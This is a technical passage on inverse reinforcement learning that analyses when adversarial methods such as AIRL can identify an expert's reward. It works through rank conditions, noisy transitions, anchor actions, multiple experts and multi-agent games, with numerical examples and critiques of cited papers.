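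Cao and colleagues give an even simpler counterexample, in which the expert has only one action and every transition is possible. They write that Fu and colleagues do not state the role of actions precisely, and that on some interpretations the decomposability condition is insufficient. This understates the problem, because decomposability requires that two states can follow the same state but not that the expert can influence which of them does.

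### What the expert's actions must be able to change

The equation for r' − r also gives the correct condition. If a non-constant Δ has the same expected value under every action in each state, then adding Δ(s) − γE[Δ(s')] to the true reward gives another state-only reward with the same policy. The new reward really is different. Where Δ is largest, the added amount is at least (1 − γ) max Δ, and where Δ is smallest, it is at most (1 − γ) min Δ, so it cannot be the same in all states. Behaviour therefore determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when constants are the only functions of the state whose expected next value is the same under every action, in every state. (As before, γ must be above zero.)

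We can check this with a matrix. Let P_a hold the transition probabilities for action a, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. Choose one action as a reference and call its matrix P₀. The condition on Δ is

(P_a − P₀) Δ = 0 for every other action a.

With n states and k actions, stacking these differences gives a matrix with n(k − 1) rows and n columns. Every row sums to zero, so constants always solve the equations and the rank is at most n − 1. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the rank equals n − 1. In the original two rooms, every row is (1, −1), so the rank is 1, as required. In the shared lottery, every entry is zero, so the rank is 0 and the reward is not identified.

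Cao and colleagues prove the same condition in terms of kernels. The kernel of a matrix is the set of vectors it sends to zero. The reward is identified when the kernels of all the differences P_a − P₀ have only the constant vectors in common. Kang calls this a completeness condition on the transition rule and warns that it can fail even when the actions lead to different lotteries.

Such a failure can occur with just three rooms. From any room, action A leads to room 2, while action B leads to room 1 or room 3 with equal probability. With γ = 0.9, the expert takes action B with probability 0.611 whether the rewards in rooms 1, 2 and 3 are (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) or (0.5, 0, 0.5). We can't infer from its choices how room 1 compares with room 3, because they depend only on how room 2 compares with the average of the other two. Every row of the stacked matrix is (0.5, −1, 0.5), so its rank is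 1 when it should be 2. A third action that always leads to room 1 would add the row (1, −1, 0) and raise the rank to 2.

Decomposability is still necessary, because separate groups of states can have different constants. Cao and colleagues also show that decomposability is sufficient if each state has at least as many linearly independent lotteries as possible next states. Combinations of the actions can then isolate each next state, as deterministic actions would. The three rooms do not meet this condition, because there are only two lotteries over three next states.

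That stronger requirement is not essential, because evidence from different states can be combined. Fu and colleagues' random test problems had 16 states and four actions, so the stacked matrix has 48 rows and needs a rank of 15. If every state can be reached from every other in one step and the transition probabilities are drawn from a continuous distribution, the rank is 15 with probability 1, even though each state offers only four lotteries.

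The same matrix shows whether any state-only reward can explain an expert. The differences in log probability between actions must equal γ(P_a − P₀)V for some set of values V, and when there are more equations than unknowns, such values may not exist. Suppose each action in the two rooms leads to the chosen room with probability 0.8, and an expert takes action 1 with probability 0.632 in room 1 but 0.5 in room 2. The log-odds in room 1 imply that V(1) − V(2) is 1, and those in room 2 imply that it is 0, so no state-only reward fits. Cao and colleagues suggest a least-squares fit for such cases. Here it would set the difference to 0.5, leaving unexplained log-odds for action 1 of 0.27 in room 1 and −0.27 in room 2.

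A matrix can also have the right rank and still be of little practical use. Cao and colleagues remark, about a related system of equations, that errors in the estimated policy do little harm only if the system is well conditioned, meaning that no direction other than the constants is close to unidentified. Suppose an observer knows the transition rule and wants to estimate the difference in reward between the two rooms with a standard error of 0.1. The rank is 1 whether the doors work always, 80% of the time, or 51% of the time, but the observer needs about 600 of the expert's choices in the first case, about 1,500 in the second, and about 1.2 million in the third.

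### A score that depends on luck

Even when the behaviour identifies the reward, AIRL can fail because its score has the wrong form. At the equilibrium described earlier, the score must equal log π_E(a|s), which depends only on the state and action. The two-part score, g(s) + γh(s') − h(s), also depends on the next state. With deterministic transitions, the state and action determine the next state, so the two can agree. With random transitions, the same state and action can lead to different next states, so the score changes with the outcome while log π_E(a|s) does not.

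Fu and colleagues address this in one sentence, suggesting that in a random environment the score can be viewed as a single-sample estimate of the soft advantage. This is correct if g is the true reward and h is the true value function, because the average of the score over next states is then the soft advantage. A learner trained on that score would also copy the expert, since its objective depends on the average score. But the discriminator's classification loss is computed on each sample separately, so training need not produce that score.

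An example of what training produces is the slippery rooms, where the expert reaches the room it chose with probability 0.8. As before, the two actions' Q values differ by 0.54, and the expert takes action 1 with probability 0.632 in either room. The actions' probabilities of reaching room 1 differ by 0.6, so every row of the stacked matrix is (0.6, −0.6) and the reward is identified.

Now suppose the learner already copies the expert perfectly, and train the discriminator to its optimum. The score sees only the current room and the next one. Consider all the samples that share a given pair of rooms, and let w₁ and w₂ be the shares of them in which the action was 1 or 2. These shares are the same for the expert's samples and the learner's. Write F for exp f, and π₁ and π₂ for the two action probabilities, 0.632 and 0.368. The derivative of the discriminator's objective with respect to f is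 zero when its average output is 1/2:

w₁ F/(F + π₁) + w₂ F/(F + π₂) = 1/2.

Multiplying out, and using π₁ + π₂ = 1, gives a quadratic equation:

F² − 2bF − π₁π₂ = 0, with b = 1/2 − w₁π₂ − w₂π₁.

Its positive solution is F = b + √(b² + π₁π₂), where π₁π₂ = 0.2326. The shares follow from Bayes' rule. For example, for samples that end in room 1, w₁ = (0.632 × 0.8) / (0.632 × 0.8 + 0.368 × 0.2) ≈ 0.873.

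| Next room | w₁ | b | Best F | Best score f | Score from the true reward and values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.873 | 0.098 | 0.591 | −0.527 | −0.279 |
| 2 | 0.300 | −0.053 | 0.433 | −0.838 | −1.179 |

These numbers don't depend on the current room, because the expert's policy and the doors are the same in both rooms. The two-part score can therefore match them exactly. Matching them requires 0.9[h(1) − h(2)] = −0.527 + 0.838 = 0.311, so h(1) − h(2) = 0.346. The score can't depend on the current room either, so g(1) − h(1) must equal g(2) − h(2), and g(1) − g(2) is also 0.346. The reward head's difference between the rooms is therefore about 0.35 instead of 1.

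Under this score, the learner's two Q values differ by 0.54 × 0.346 = 0.187, so its best response is to take action 1 with probability 0.547. This differs from the expert's policy, so copying the expert is not an equilibrium.

The true reward and values, in the last column, would leave the learner's policy unchanged, but they make a worse classifier. Their loss is 1.418, compared with 1.397 for the best two-part score and 1.386 for guessing. As with GAN-GCL, this is because the true reward counts luck, which does not help tell the expert from the learner.

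The best score is close to an average of log π_E over the actions that could have led to the next room. For room 1 that average is 0.873 × (−0.459) + 0.127 × (−0.999) = −0.528, almost exactly the score in the table. This explains why the reward shrinks so much. Slippery doors weaken the expert's preference between actions by a factor of 0.6, and the recovered difference shrinks by roughly another factor of 0.6 because the next room is an unreliable record of which action the expert took. So the recovered difference is approximately the square of the difference in the actions' chances of reaching room 1.

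| Chance that the chosen door works | Expert's probability of action 1 | Reward difference implied at the expert's policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.711 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.692 | 0.79 |
| 0.90 | 0.673 | 0.61 |
| 0.80 | 0.632 | 0.35 |
| 0.60 | 0.545 | 0.04 |

In the slippery rooms, training still has an equilibrium, but the learner's policy there differs from the expert's. As the learner becomes more random than the expert, it visits room 1 less often, and the score starts to favour room 1 to account for the difference in occupancy. If both start in room 1, the two effects balance when the learner takes action 1 with probability 0.567 and the reward head's outputs for the two rooms differ by 0.50. This difference favours the correct room but is half what it should be. In the original building with reliable doors, a new learner trained on this reward would head for room 1 with probability 0.611,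 compared with 0.711 under the true reward.

If the reward head also takes the action as input, the method can imitate the expert again, because the score can equal log π_E exactly. This requires h to have the same value at every state that a single action might lead to. In the slippery rooms, each action can lead to either room, so h must be constant and g must be log π_E plus a constant. With random transitions of this kind, the action-dependent head can therefore learn only this trivial reward, whereas deterministic transitions allow infinitely many rewards. This would explain why that head recovered something close to the soft advantage in Fu and colleagues' random 16-state problems.

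Their success with the state-only head in the same problems is harder to explain, because the blurring described above should have distorted the reward even though it was identified. The blurring would have had little effect if each action usually led to one particular state, as the row for 0.95 suggests. A modest error also might not be visible in a colour-coded picture of the rewards.

### A rank condition on the wrong matrix

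Zhang and colleagues also find the decomposability argument unsatisfactory and replace it with a different rank condition. They start from the same equation for r' − r, but average it over the actions the expert takes. If P is the resulting matrix of transition probabilities from state to state under the expert's policy, and I is the identity matrix, the equation becomes

r' − r = (I − γP) Δ.

They argue that if P − I has rank n − 1, then as γ approaches 1 the only solutions are constants, so Δ is constant and AIRL recovers the reward. In a later paper, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou call the condition necessary and sufficient.

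The averaging step discards the information that identifies the reward. Before averaging, each state has one equation per action, and these equations can all hold only if the expected value of Δ is the same under every action. After averaging, each state has only one equation, and any Δ satisfies it for a suitable r'. The rank condition shows that constants are the only solutions of (P − I)Δ = 0, but this settles the question only if r' − r is already known to be zero, and r' − r is what the proof is meant to determine. Letting γ approach 1 doesn't help, and for any γ below 1 the matrix γP − I has full rank, so the version of the condition that includes γ never holds.

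The shared lottery shows this. Every entry of P is 0.5, so P − I has rows (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) and rank 1, which is n − 1. The condition therefore holds, but every state-only reward fits the expert.

The condition tests whether the expert always ends up in the same part of the environment. By a standard result on Markov chains, P − I has rank n − 1 exactly when there is only one closed set of states (a set the expert never leaves after entering) that contains no smaller closed set. This is reasonable to want when collecting data, but it has little to do with separating rewards from values.

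Zhang and colleagues use a three-state example to show that decomposability is too weak. From state 2, the expert moves to each of the three states with probability 1/3, and it never leaves state 1 or 3. The three states share a predecessor, so the environment is decomposable, but P − I has rank 1 instead of 2. They conclude that AIRL cannot recover the reward.

Two environments can have the same P here and differ in whether the behaviour identifies the reward, so no condition on P alone can tell them apart. In the first, state 2 has three actions, each of which always leads to a different state. The expert chooses evenly among them, which shows that the three states have equal values. If the three states also offer the same number of actions, their rewards are equal, and the reward is identified. In the second, every action in state 2 leads to each of the three states with equal probability,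 and the behaviour reveals nothing about the reward. The first environment is deterministic and decomposable, and it shows that the rank condition is unnecessary as well as insufficient.

Since the transition matrix P is usually unknown, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou ask whether their condition is likely to hold in large environments. They treat each row of P as a random draw from a flat Dirichlet distribution, so every set of next-state probabilities is equally likely. They prove that one singular value of P − I is zero and that, with high probability, the others are close to 1, with a gap that shrinks at least as fast as about n^(−1/4) as the number of states n grows. (A singular value measures how much a matrix stretches vectors in a particular direction, and the rank is the number of singular values above zero.) Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states match this result. It also holds with a limited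 number of obstacles, which set some transition probabilities to zero, although the singular values move further from 1 as the obstacles get wider.

Each row of a random transition matrix P spreads its probability over all n states, so each entry is about 1/n. If every entry were exactly 1/n, P − I would have one singular value of zero and n − 1 equal to 1. Random variation in the entries changes these singular values by at most about 2/√n, or 0.04 for 2,500 states. Proving that P − I has rank n − 1 doesn't require random-matrix theory, because a matrix of strictly positive transition probabilities has only one closed set of states.

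The theorem is sound, but it concerns P − I, which doesn't determine whether the reward is identified. That depends on the stacked difference. If there are two actions, each with its own random transition matrix, the stacked difference has rank n − 1 with probability 1, so the reward is identified in principle. But both actions lead to almost every state with nearly equal probability. If the values of 2,500 states have a standard deviation of 1, the expected next values of the two actions typically differ by only 0.028. With γ = 0.9, the expert then takes the better action about 50.6% of the time. As the environment grows, P − I stays well conditioned, but the expert's choices become less informative.

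Zhang, Zhou and Zhou infer from their theorem that poor transfer must come from the reinforcement learning algorithm, not AIRL's design. Their experiments show that the algorithm matters, but the theorem does not rule out problems with identification or with the form of the score.

### Putting the transition model into the score

Zhan and colleagues change the score so that it no longer depends on luck. Their method learns a model of the transition rule during training and replaces the potential of the actual next state with its expected value under that model:

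f(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[φ(s')|s,a] − φ(s).

R is the reward head and φ is the shaping head. This score has the same form as the soft advantage whether or not the environment is random.

In the slippery rooms, a state-only version of this score solves the problem. The scores of the two actions differ by 0.9 × 0.6 × [φ(1) − φ(2)], and setting this to 0.54 gives φ(1) − φ(2) = 1. Each action has the same score in both rooms, so the reward head's output is also exactly 1 higher in room 1 than in room 2. The score equals log π_E, so copying the expert is an equilibrium again. The earlier proof that this is the only equilibrium also applies, because the reward head can account for any difference in occupancy.

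The result depends on the transition model. If the model puts the chance that a door works at 0.85 instead of 0.8, the recovered difference falls to 0.86, and if the model puts it at 0.75, the difference rises to 1.2. Zhan and colleagues prove a general bound. For every reward that explains the expert under the true transition rule, there is one that explains it under the learned rule and differs by at most

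γ/(1 − γ) × (number of states) × (model error) × (largest possible reward).

The argument assigns both rewards the same value function, so they differ only in the expected value of the next state. The bound is loose, since with γ = 0.9, 1,000 states and a model error of 0.05, it is 450 times the largest possible reward. It also compares two sets of rewards and doesn't determine which reward from either set training will produce.

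That choice is the identification problem, which the new score does not address. In the shared lottery, the expected potential is the same for both actions, so for any φ, some state-only reward head makes the score equal log π_E. Kang makes this point for the general case. Even with the expectation in the score, recovering the reward requires that constants be the only functions whose expected value is the same under every action.

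Zhan and colleagues' version constrains the reward less than this, because its reward head takes the action as input. Any φ can then fit, whatever the environment, including a constant φ with the trivial reward. They prove that their shaping leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged under every transition rule, but this holds only if the expected potential is recalculated for each rule. A user who saves the score as a fixed number for each state and action, then reuses it after the doors change, is reusing the trivial reward.

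The method imitates well in noisy environments. Zhan and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to simulated robot tasks and compared four methods. The table gives the best scores with ten demonstrations. GAIL and AIRL trained for 10 million steps, and the other two for 1 million.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | AIRL | Discriminator-actor-critic | Transition-aware method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
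| Hopper | 1,786 | 1,267 | 2,092 | 1,000 | 2,408 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,567 | 369 | 464 | 10 | 889 |
| Walker | 3,109 | 1,263 | 1,171 | 101 | 2,509 |

With 1,000 demonstrations, the method's advantage over AIRL shrinks to 4% on the hopper and 15% on the walker. The method also beat a version of AIRL adapted to images on two Atari games, where the simulator randomly repeats actions. It scored 323 against 148 on Space Invaders and 14,400 against 1,200 on BattleZone.

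The better score probably explains only part of these gains. The method also uses its transition model to generate extra training data, and Zhan and colleagues report that both changes contribute. Discriminator-actor-critic did worst on all three tasks with ten demonstrations, even though its classifier uses only states and actions, so randomness in the next state cannot distort it. With 1,000 demonstrations, it scored slightly higher than the transition-aware method on the walker (3,531 against 3,498). All these scores measure imitation in the environment used for training, where the trivial reward would do as well as the true one.

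## Extra evidence and assumptions that identify the reward

If the reward depends on actions, one expert's choices leave one number per state undetermined, and a better score function does not determine it. An observer can determine these numbers by knowing some of the reward values, watching the expert in a second environment, or assuming that the reward has a simple structure. Otherwise, the observer can leave the numbers undetermined and use the reward only for purposes they do not affect.

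### Known payoffs

Economists often assume that they know the payoff of one action, called the anchor action, in every state. This action is usually the choice to do nothing, such as not entering a market. According to Kang, Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that these known payoffs determine the whole reward if the observer also knows the transition rule and the discount factor. This holds even if the reward depends on the action and transitions are random.

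Write a* for the anchor action and g(s) for its known payoff. The proof has three steps.

1. The Hotz–Miller inversion gives Q(s,a) − Q(s,a*) for every action, so Q for the anchor determines all the others.
2. For the anchor, log π(a*|s) = Q(s,a*) − V(s), and Q(s,a*) is g(s) plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Combining the two gives

   V(s) = g(s) − log π(a*|s) + γ E[V(s') | s,a*].

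   Only V is unknown here. Changing V by at most d changes the right-hand side by at most γd, so there is exactly one solution.
3. With V known, Cao and colleagues' formula gives the reward:

   r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s') | s,a].

Suppose the observer of the two rooms knows that action 2 has reward 1 in room 1 and 0 in room 2. Step 2 gives V(2) = 1.241 + 0.9V(2), so V(2) = 12.41, and V(1) = 1 + 1.241 + 0.9 × 12.41 = 13.41. Step 3 then gives the correct rewards for action 1, which are 1 in room 1 and 0 in room 2.

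Economists often set the anchor's payoff to zero by convention. Kang calls this a normalisation rather than a restriction, because any policy is consistent with some reward whose anchor payoff is zero, but the convention still affects predictions. If the observer sets action 2's payoff to zero in both rooms, both values come out as 12.41 and the reward is 0.9 for taking action 1 in either room. This reward describes the expert who cares only about action 1, and it gives the wrong prediction after the door swap. If the assumed anchor payoff is wrong by the same amount in every state, only the harmless constant changes. The zero convention is therefore safe for transfer only if the anchor's true payoff is the same in every state.

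*Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020) combines an anchor with AIRL. It trains AIRL with an unrestricted score, keeps the policy and discards the score. It then solves the equation in step 2 by repeated regression on the time steps where the expert took the anchor action, and estimates the expected next value in step 3 with one more regression. This combination is sound under any transition rule, because the equilibrium policy is the expert's when the score is an unrestricted function of state and action. Kang limits the combination of AIRL and anchors to deterministic transitions, but that limit applies to the two-part score, which depends on the next state, and not to the unrestricted score used here.

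Its weak point is that the value regression learns only from anchor steps, which may be rare. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) replaces the known action with a known policy μ. To see why this works, rearrange the soft-advantage identity into

V(s) = r(s,a) − log π(a|s) + γ E[V(s') | s,a],

which holds for every action. Averaging over μ's actions and substituting repeatedly for V gives

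V(s) = the expected value, under μ, of Σₜ γᵗ [ r(sₜ,aₜ) − log π(aₜ|sₜ) ].

So the observer needs to know only μ's average reward in each state, g(s) = Σₐ μ(a|s) r(s,a). An anchor is the special case in which μ always takes the same action. For example, a hospital might know the average outcome of standard care for each condition but not the outcome of each treatment.

The paper's method, GenPQR, also learns from every step in the data. The paper compared it with Deep PQR, using the same AIRL policy estimate for both. With 200 trajectories and a rare anchor, the mean squared error of the reward was 2.60 for Deep PQR and 0.91 for GenPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a common anchor, the gap was small (0.70 against 0.60), and both methods' rewards correlated with the true reward at only 0.73. With 40 actions, Deep PQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. All these tests used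 deterministic transitions, so they do not show how well either method works with random ones.

The paper also bounds how much errors in the policy estimate can affect the reward. With γ = 0.9 and data that cover μ perfectly, the reward's error is at most ten times the error in log π, plus the error in estimating Q. If μ always takes an action that the expert takes 1% of the time, the factor of ten in the bound rises to at least 910. The actual error may be smaller, but the bound is a good reason to choose an anchor that the expert uses often.

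Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same assumption, including the case g = 0, in which the known policy earns zero expected reward in every state. They study how best to transfer the reward to an environment with a different transition rule, discount factor or entropy weight. They solve the equations for both environments together, because estimating the reward first and then using it to solve the new environment would carry any first-stage error directly into the new reward. They prove that, with the joint method, small errors in the first environment's value function have no first-order effect on the result, although sampling error in the transitions remains. The method requires demonstrations that cover the states and actions that matter in the new environment.

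Solving the equations together can still give a wrong reward if g is wrong. For example, if the observer of the two rooms assumes that a coin-tosser earns zero in each room, the equations give a reward of 0.45 for action 1 and −0.45 for action 2, which is the trivial reward plus a constant.

### Experts in more than one environment

Suppose two soft-optimal experts share a reward but have different discount factors, γ₁ and γ₂, or face different transition rules, P¹ and P². Each expert's policy and values must imply the same reward, so for every state and action

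log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁ Σₛ' P¹(s'|s,a) V₁(s') = log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ₂ Σₛ' P²(s'|s,a) V₂(s').

With n states and k actions, this is a system of nk linear equations in 2n unknown values. Adding c to V₁ and c(1 − γ₁)/(1 − γ₂) to V₂ preserves every equation, so the rank is at most 2n − 1. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the rank reaches 2n − 1. Cao and colleagues had already proved an equivalent result under a condition that is harder to check.

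If the rank is 2n − 1, the equations determine V₁ up to a constant, and V₁ and π₁ together determine the reward. If the rank is lower, the values can change by more than a constant and still satisfy every equation. The reward then also changes by more than a constant, because adding a constant to the reward only adds a constant to the values.

In the two rooms, suppose the second expert has γ₂ = 0.5. It takes action 1 with probability 0.622, so its log-odds are 0.5 instead of 0.9. Write D₁ and D₂ for each expert's V(1) − V(2). Both experts behave the same way in both rooms, so subtracting the equation for action 1 in room 2 from the one for action 1 in room 1 gives D₁ = D₂. Subtracting the equation for action 2 in room 1 from the one for action 1 there gives

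0.9 − 0.9D₁ = 0.5 − 0.5D₂.

The solution is D₁ = D₂ = 1, so action 1 has no reward of its own and room 1 is worth 1 more than room 2. One of the four equations is redundant, so the rank is 3, as required. Under the other two rewards considered earlier for this expert, the impatient expert would have taken action 1 with probability 0.711 or 0.786.

A second expert with γ₂ = 0.9 in the building with swapped doors also gives a rank of 3, but the observer needs far fewer choices to estimate D equally precisely. The table shows how many choices from each expert give a standard error of 0.1 when the observer pools both rooms and uses D₁ = D₂.

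| Second expert | Choices needed from each expert |
|---|---|
| Same doors, γ₂ = 0.89 | About 9.7 million |
| Same doors, γ₂ = 0.5 | About 5,700 |
| Swapped doors, γ₂ = 0.9 | About 300 |

This is why conditions that guarantee transfer for exactly known policies can fail with finite demonstrations. In practice, transfer depends on the system's second-smallest singular value, σ. An error of size ε in the log-probabilities can change the fitted values by up to ε/σ, apart from the free constant. If the resulting reward is wrong by at most δ for every state and action, a learner that optimises it in a new environment loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) in total, or 20δ when γ = 0.9. Estimating the transition rules adds to the problem, because small errors can make a rank-deficient matrix appear to have full rank. Rolland and colleagues show that the true rank is 2n − 1 if the estimated matrix has σ above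 ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where ε now bounds the error in each action's transition matrix.

When the experts differ only in their discount factors, Rolland and colleagues' condition reduces to the earlier one for a single expert and a state-only reward, which requires the stacked matrix to have rank n − 1. A second discount factor thus removes the need to assume a state-only reward, but the experts' actions must still have enough influence on the next state. The courier who alternates between pick-ups and deliveries does not meet this condition, so observing both a patient and an impatient courier still would not reveal how much pick-ups are worth relative to deliveries.

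Some ambiguities remain no matter how many experts we observe. Suppose the state includes the weather, which the expert cannot affect. Adding 100 to the reward on sunny days adds the same amount to every policy's total, so it doesn't change any expert's choices in any climate. Rolland and colleagues call such variables exogenous and prove that they always prevent full identification. Exogenous variables are common in economics, where firms respond to demand and prices they do not control.

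Two experts also provide a check on the model. A grid of 100 squares with four actions gives 400 equations, and at most 199 can be independent, so at least 201 are available as checks. If the experts have different rewards, or are not soft-optimal, the equations will usually have no exact solution. A single expert can also meet the shared-reward assumption, and Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one expert adapt as its environment changes.

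The simplest way to use this with an adversarial learner is to train AIRL separately in each environment, with unrestricted scores, and then solve the linear system. One could also train two discriminators with a shared reward head and a separate shaping head for each environment. With deterministic transitions, copying both experts is still an equilibrium of that design. But the earlier proof that there is no other equilibrium does not apply, because one reward head cannot account for two different gaps in occupancy.

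### Structured rewards

If the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, a single expert may be enough. The unknowns are then the n values and the d weights. If the features are linearly independent and no combination of them is constant, the expert's policy determines the weights if and only if the combined system has rank n + d. If some combination is constant, the required rank is n + d − 1, and the reward is determined only up to an additive constant.

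The choice of features matters more than their number. If the reward in the two rooms can include a bonus for being in room 1 and a bonus for taking action 1, the rank is 3 when it should be 4, because a bonus of 1 for room 1 has the same effect on behaviour as a bonus of 0.9 for action 1. If the second feature is instead a penalty for changing rooms, the rank rises to 4, although this reward also depends on the action. The penalty encourages the expert to stay in whichever room it is already in, while the bonus for room 1 encourages it to choose room 1 from either room.

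Rolland and colleagues test known features on a 400-state model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies on its own. Because productivity is exogenous, data from two experts cannot identify an unrestricted reward. But when the reward is a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, the rank is 803 (2 × 400 + 3), and the method recovers all three weights exactly.

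Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) assume less in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*. They study experts who act for a fixed number of steps and whose rewards may change over time, which leaves n numbers in the reward undetermined at every step instead of n in total. The rewards that fit such an expert are the solutions of one linear system, and a structural assumption narrows them down.

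One of their assumptions is that the reward changes as rarely as possible. Their algorithm starts at the deadline and works backwards, extending each interval until no constant reward can explain the choices in it, and then starts a new interval. Finding the fewest changes in a sequence can be very hard in general, but here the algorithm finds the exact minimum in polynomial time. It works because the values at the end of an interval do not affect whether a constant reward can explain the interval. If those values change by w(s), adding w(s) − γE[w(s')] to the reward at every step compensates, and the reward stays constant over time. (The paper's own proof changes only the reward at the last step, which would introduce a switch, but potential shaping repairs it.)

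In the earlier two-room example with a deadline, the expert is equally likely to take each action at its last choice. The true reward explains this without changing, whereas a reward of 0.9 for action 1 would have to drop to zero for that choice, so the assumption selects the true reward.

The other assumption is that the rewards at every time step are a weighted sum of the same few unknown features, with weights that vary over time. A matrix with one column of rewards per time step then has low rank. Minimising rank directly is hard, so Shehab and colleagues use convex relaxations, whose solutions may not have the lowest possible rank.

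Neither assumption helps with the standard problem, in which the reward never changes and there is no deadline. Every reward that fits is then constant over time, so it has no switches and gives a matrix of rank at most one. An adversarial learner could use these methods only if its policy depended on the time step, and AIRL's policy usually does not.

### Uses that tolerate ambiguity

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study what an observer can do without identifying the reward. They model a data source as a function F from rewards to data, and an application as a function G from rewards to whatever the user wants, such as an optimal policy. The application tolerates the ambiguity of the data if all rewards that produce the same data also give the same result, meaning that F(R₁) = F(R₂) always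 implies G(R₁) = G(R₂).

Besides potential shaping, another possible change to rewards that depend on the next state is called S'-redistribution. It changes the rewards for an action's different outcomes but keeps the expected reward of each action in each state the same. It can also change the reward of an impossible transition by any amount. Arriving in room 2 by action 1 is impossible in the original building, but the door swap makes it possible.

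A soft-optimal policy determines the reward up to these two changes, and neither affects how the reward ranks policies in the original environment. So even the trivial reward, log π, ranks policies correctly there, and it gives the correct difference in total reward between any two of them. Starting in room 1, the expert earns 7.40 and the coin-tosser 5.50 under the true reward. Under the trivial reward they earn −6.01 and −7.91, again a difference of 1.90. After the door swap, the expert's old policy earns 1.90 less than the coin-tosser under the true reward, but still 1.90 more under the trivial reward.

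Rolland and colleagues give an exact test for whether the records of two experts generalise to a third environment, meaning that every reward that fits both experts gives an optimal policy there. The test adds the equations that a third expert would contribute, along with its n unknown values. The records generalise exactly when this raises the rank by n, which means that watching the third expert would reveal nothing new about the reward.

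This can happen even when full identification is impossible. For the investing firm with an unrestricted reward, the rank is 552 instead of the required 799, yet records from two environments, with productivity shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04, pass the test for a third with shocks of size 0.6. In a grid with random wind, observing experts under four wind patterns was enough to predict optimal behaviour under any other pattern. The main unknown in these cases is how much the expert likes the wind or the productivity level itself, which doesn't affect behaviour unless the agent gains control of it.

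### Experts who are not soft-optimal

All these remedies assume that the observer has the right model of how rewards produce choices. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study what happens when the observer assumes one model, F, but the expert follows another, G. Their main condition for F to be ε-robust to G is that the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε whenever F(R₁) = G(R₂), where R₂ is the true reward and R₁ is the one the observer infers from the same behaviour.

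Their distance measures how differently two rewards rank policies. It is half the distance between the two rewards after each is replaced by the smallest version that shaping and S'-redistribution can produce, then scaled to length 1. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if the scaled rewards are exact opposites.

Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward. In the two-room example, suppose action 2 gives a known extra reward of 0.85 each time, and the expert has a discount factor of 0.8 while the observer assumes 0.9. The expert's log-odds for action 1 are 0.8 − 0.85 = −0.05. The observer solves 0.9D − 0.85 = −0.05 and concludes that room 1 is worth 0.889 more than room 2, when the true difference is 1. With γ = 0.9, this small error reverses the ranking of every pair of policies that differ in total reward,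 so the distance is 1.

In this example, a learner that starts in room 1 and follows the inferred reward loses little. It always takes action 2 and earns 9.5, when it could have earned 10 by always taking action 1. Scaling both rewards to length 1 hides how small this loss is. A large distance therefore shows that the inferred reward misrepresents what the expert wants, but not how much a learner would lose by following it.

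A more flexible model of the expert does not necessarily help identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues' results still hold if another strongly convex penalty replaces the entropy bonus, but the observer must know which one. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that an observer cannot learn both the reward and the model of behaviour from one data set, even by preferring the simplest joint explanation. For example, an expert who likes room 1 and tends to act in its own interest makes the same choices as one who dislikes room 1 and tends to act against its own interest. Their choices would still match after any change to the doors, so an observer could not tell them apart by watching them in more buildings.

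## Several experts acting in a game

In the previous section, the reward was easier to identify because the two experts who shared it acted in different environments. When experts act in the same environment, as drivers at a junction or firms setting prices do, the best action for each can depend on what the others do. The standard model is a Markov game, in which every player chooses an action at each step, and the next state and each player's reward can depend on all the actions.

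A reward determines one soft-optimal policy for a single expert with an entropy bonus, but in a game the rewards determine only which combinations of policies are stable, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own policy. Such a combination is called a Nash equilibrium, and a game can have several. For example, if two hunters each choose stag or hare, and each earns 3 if both choose stag, 1 if both choose hare and 0 otherwise, then both choosing stag and both choosing hare are Nash equilibria.

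*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) shows that an observer learns little from one such equilibrium. If both hunters always choose stag, the observer can infer only that neither would gain by being the only one to switch to hare. These choices are also consistent with a game in which stag is best whatever the other hunter does, and with another game that has extra equilibria in which the hunters choose different animals.

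An entropy bonus makes the behaviour more informative, but it does not guarantee a unique equilibrium in every game, contrary to what Freihaut and Ramponi write. The equilibrium is unique in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and in any game if the bonus is large enough. With an entropy weight of 0.25, the hunters have three equilibria, in which each chooses stag with a probability of almost 1, 0.13 or 0.03. (Economists call these quantal response equilibria, meaning that each player is soft-optimal against the others' policies.) The hunters' rewards are the same in all three, but an observer who treats the other hunter as part of the environment would conclude from the first that stag is worth 3 more than hare, and from the last that hare is worth 0.89 more than stag.

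The proof that AIRL has only one equilibrium also fails in games. It relies on moving the learner's occupancy slightly towards the expert's, but a player in a game cannot always do this alone, because the states it reaches also depend on the other learners. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Song, Ren and colleagues, 2018), which extends GAIL to games, says that most imitation methods do not carry over because of multiple equilibria and changing environments. Each learner's environment keeps changing because the other learners are part of it.

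### An equilibrium defined by sampling

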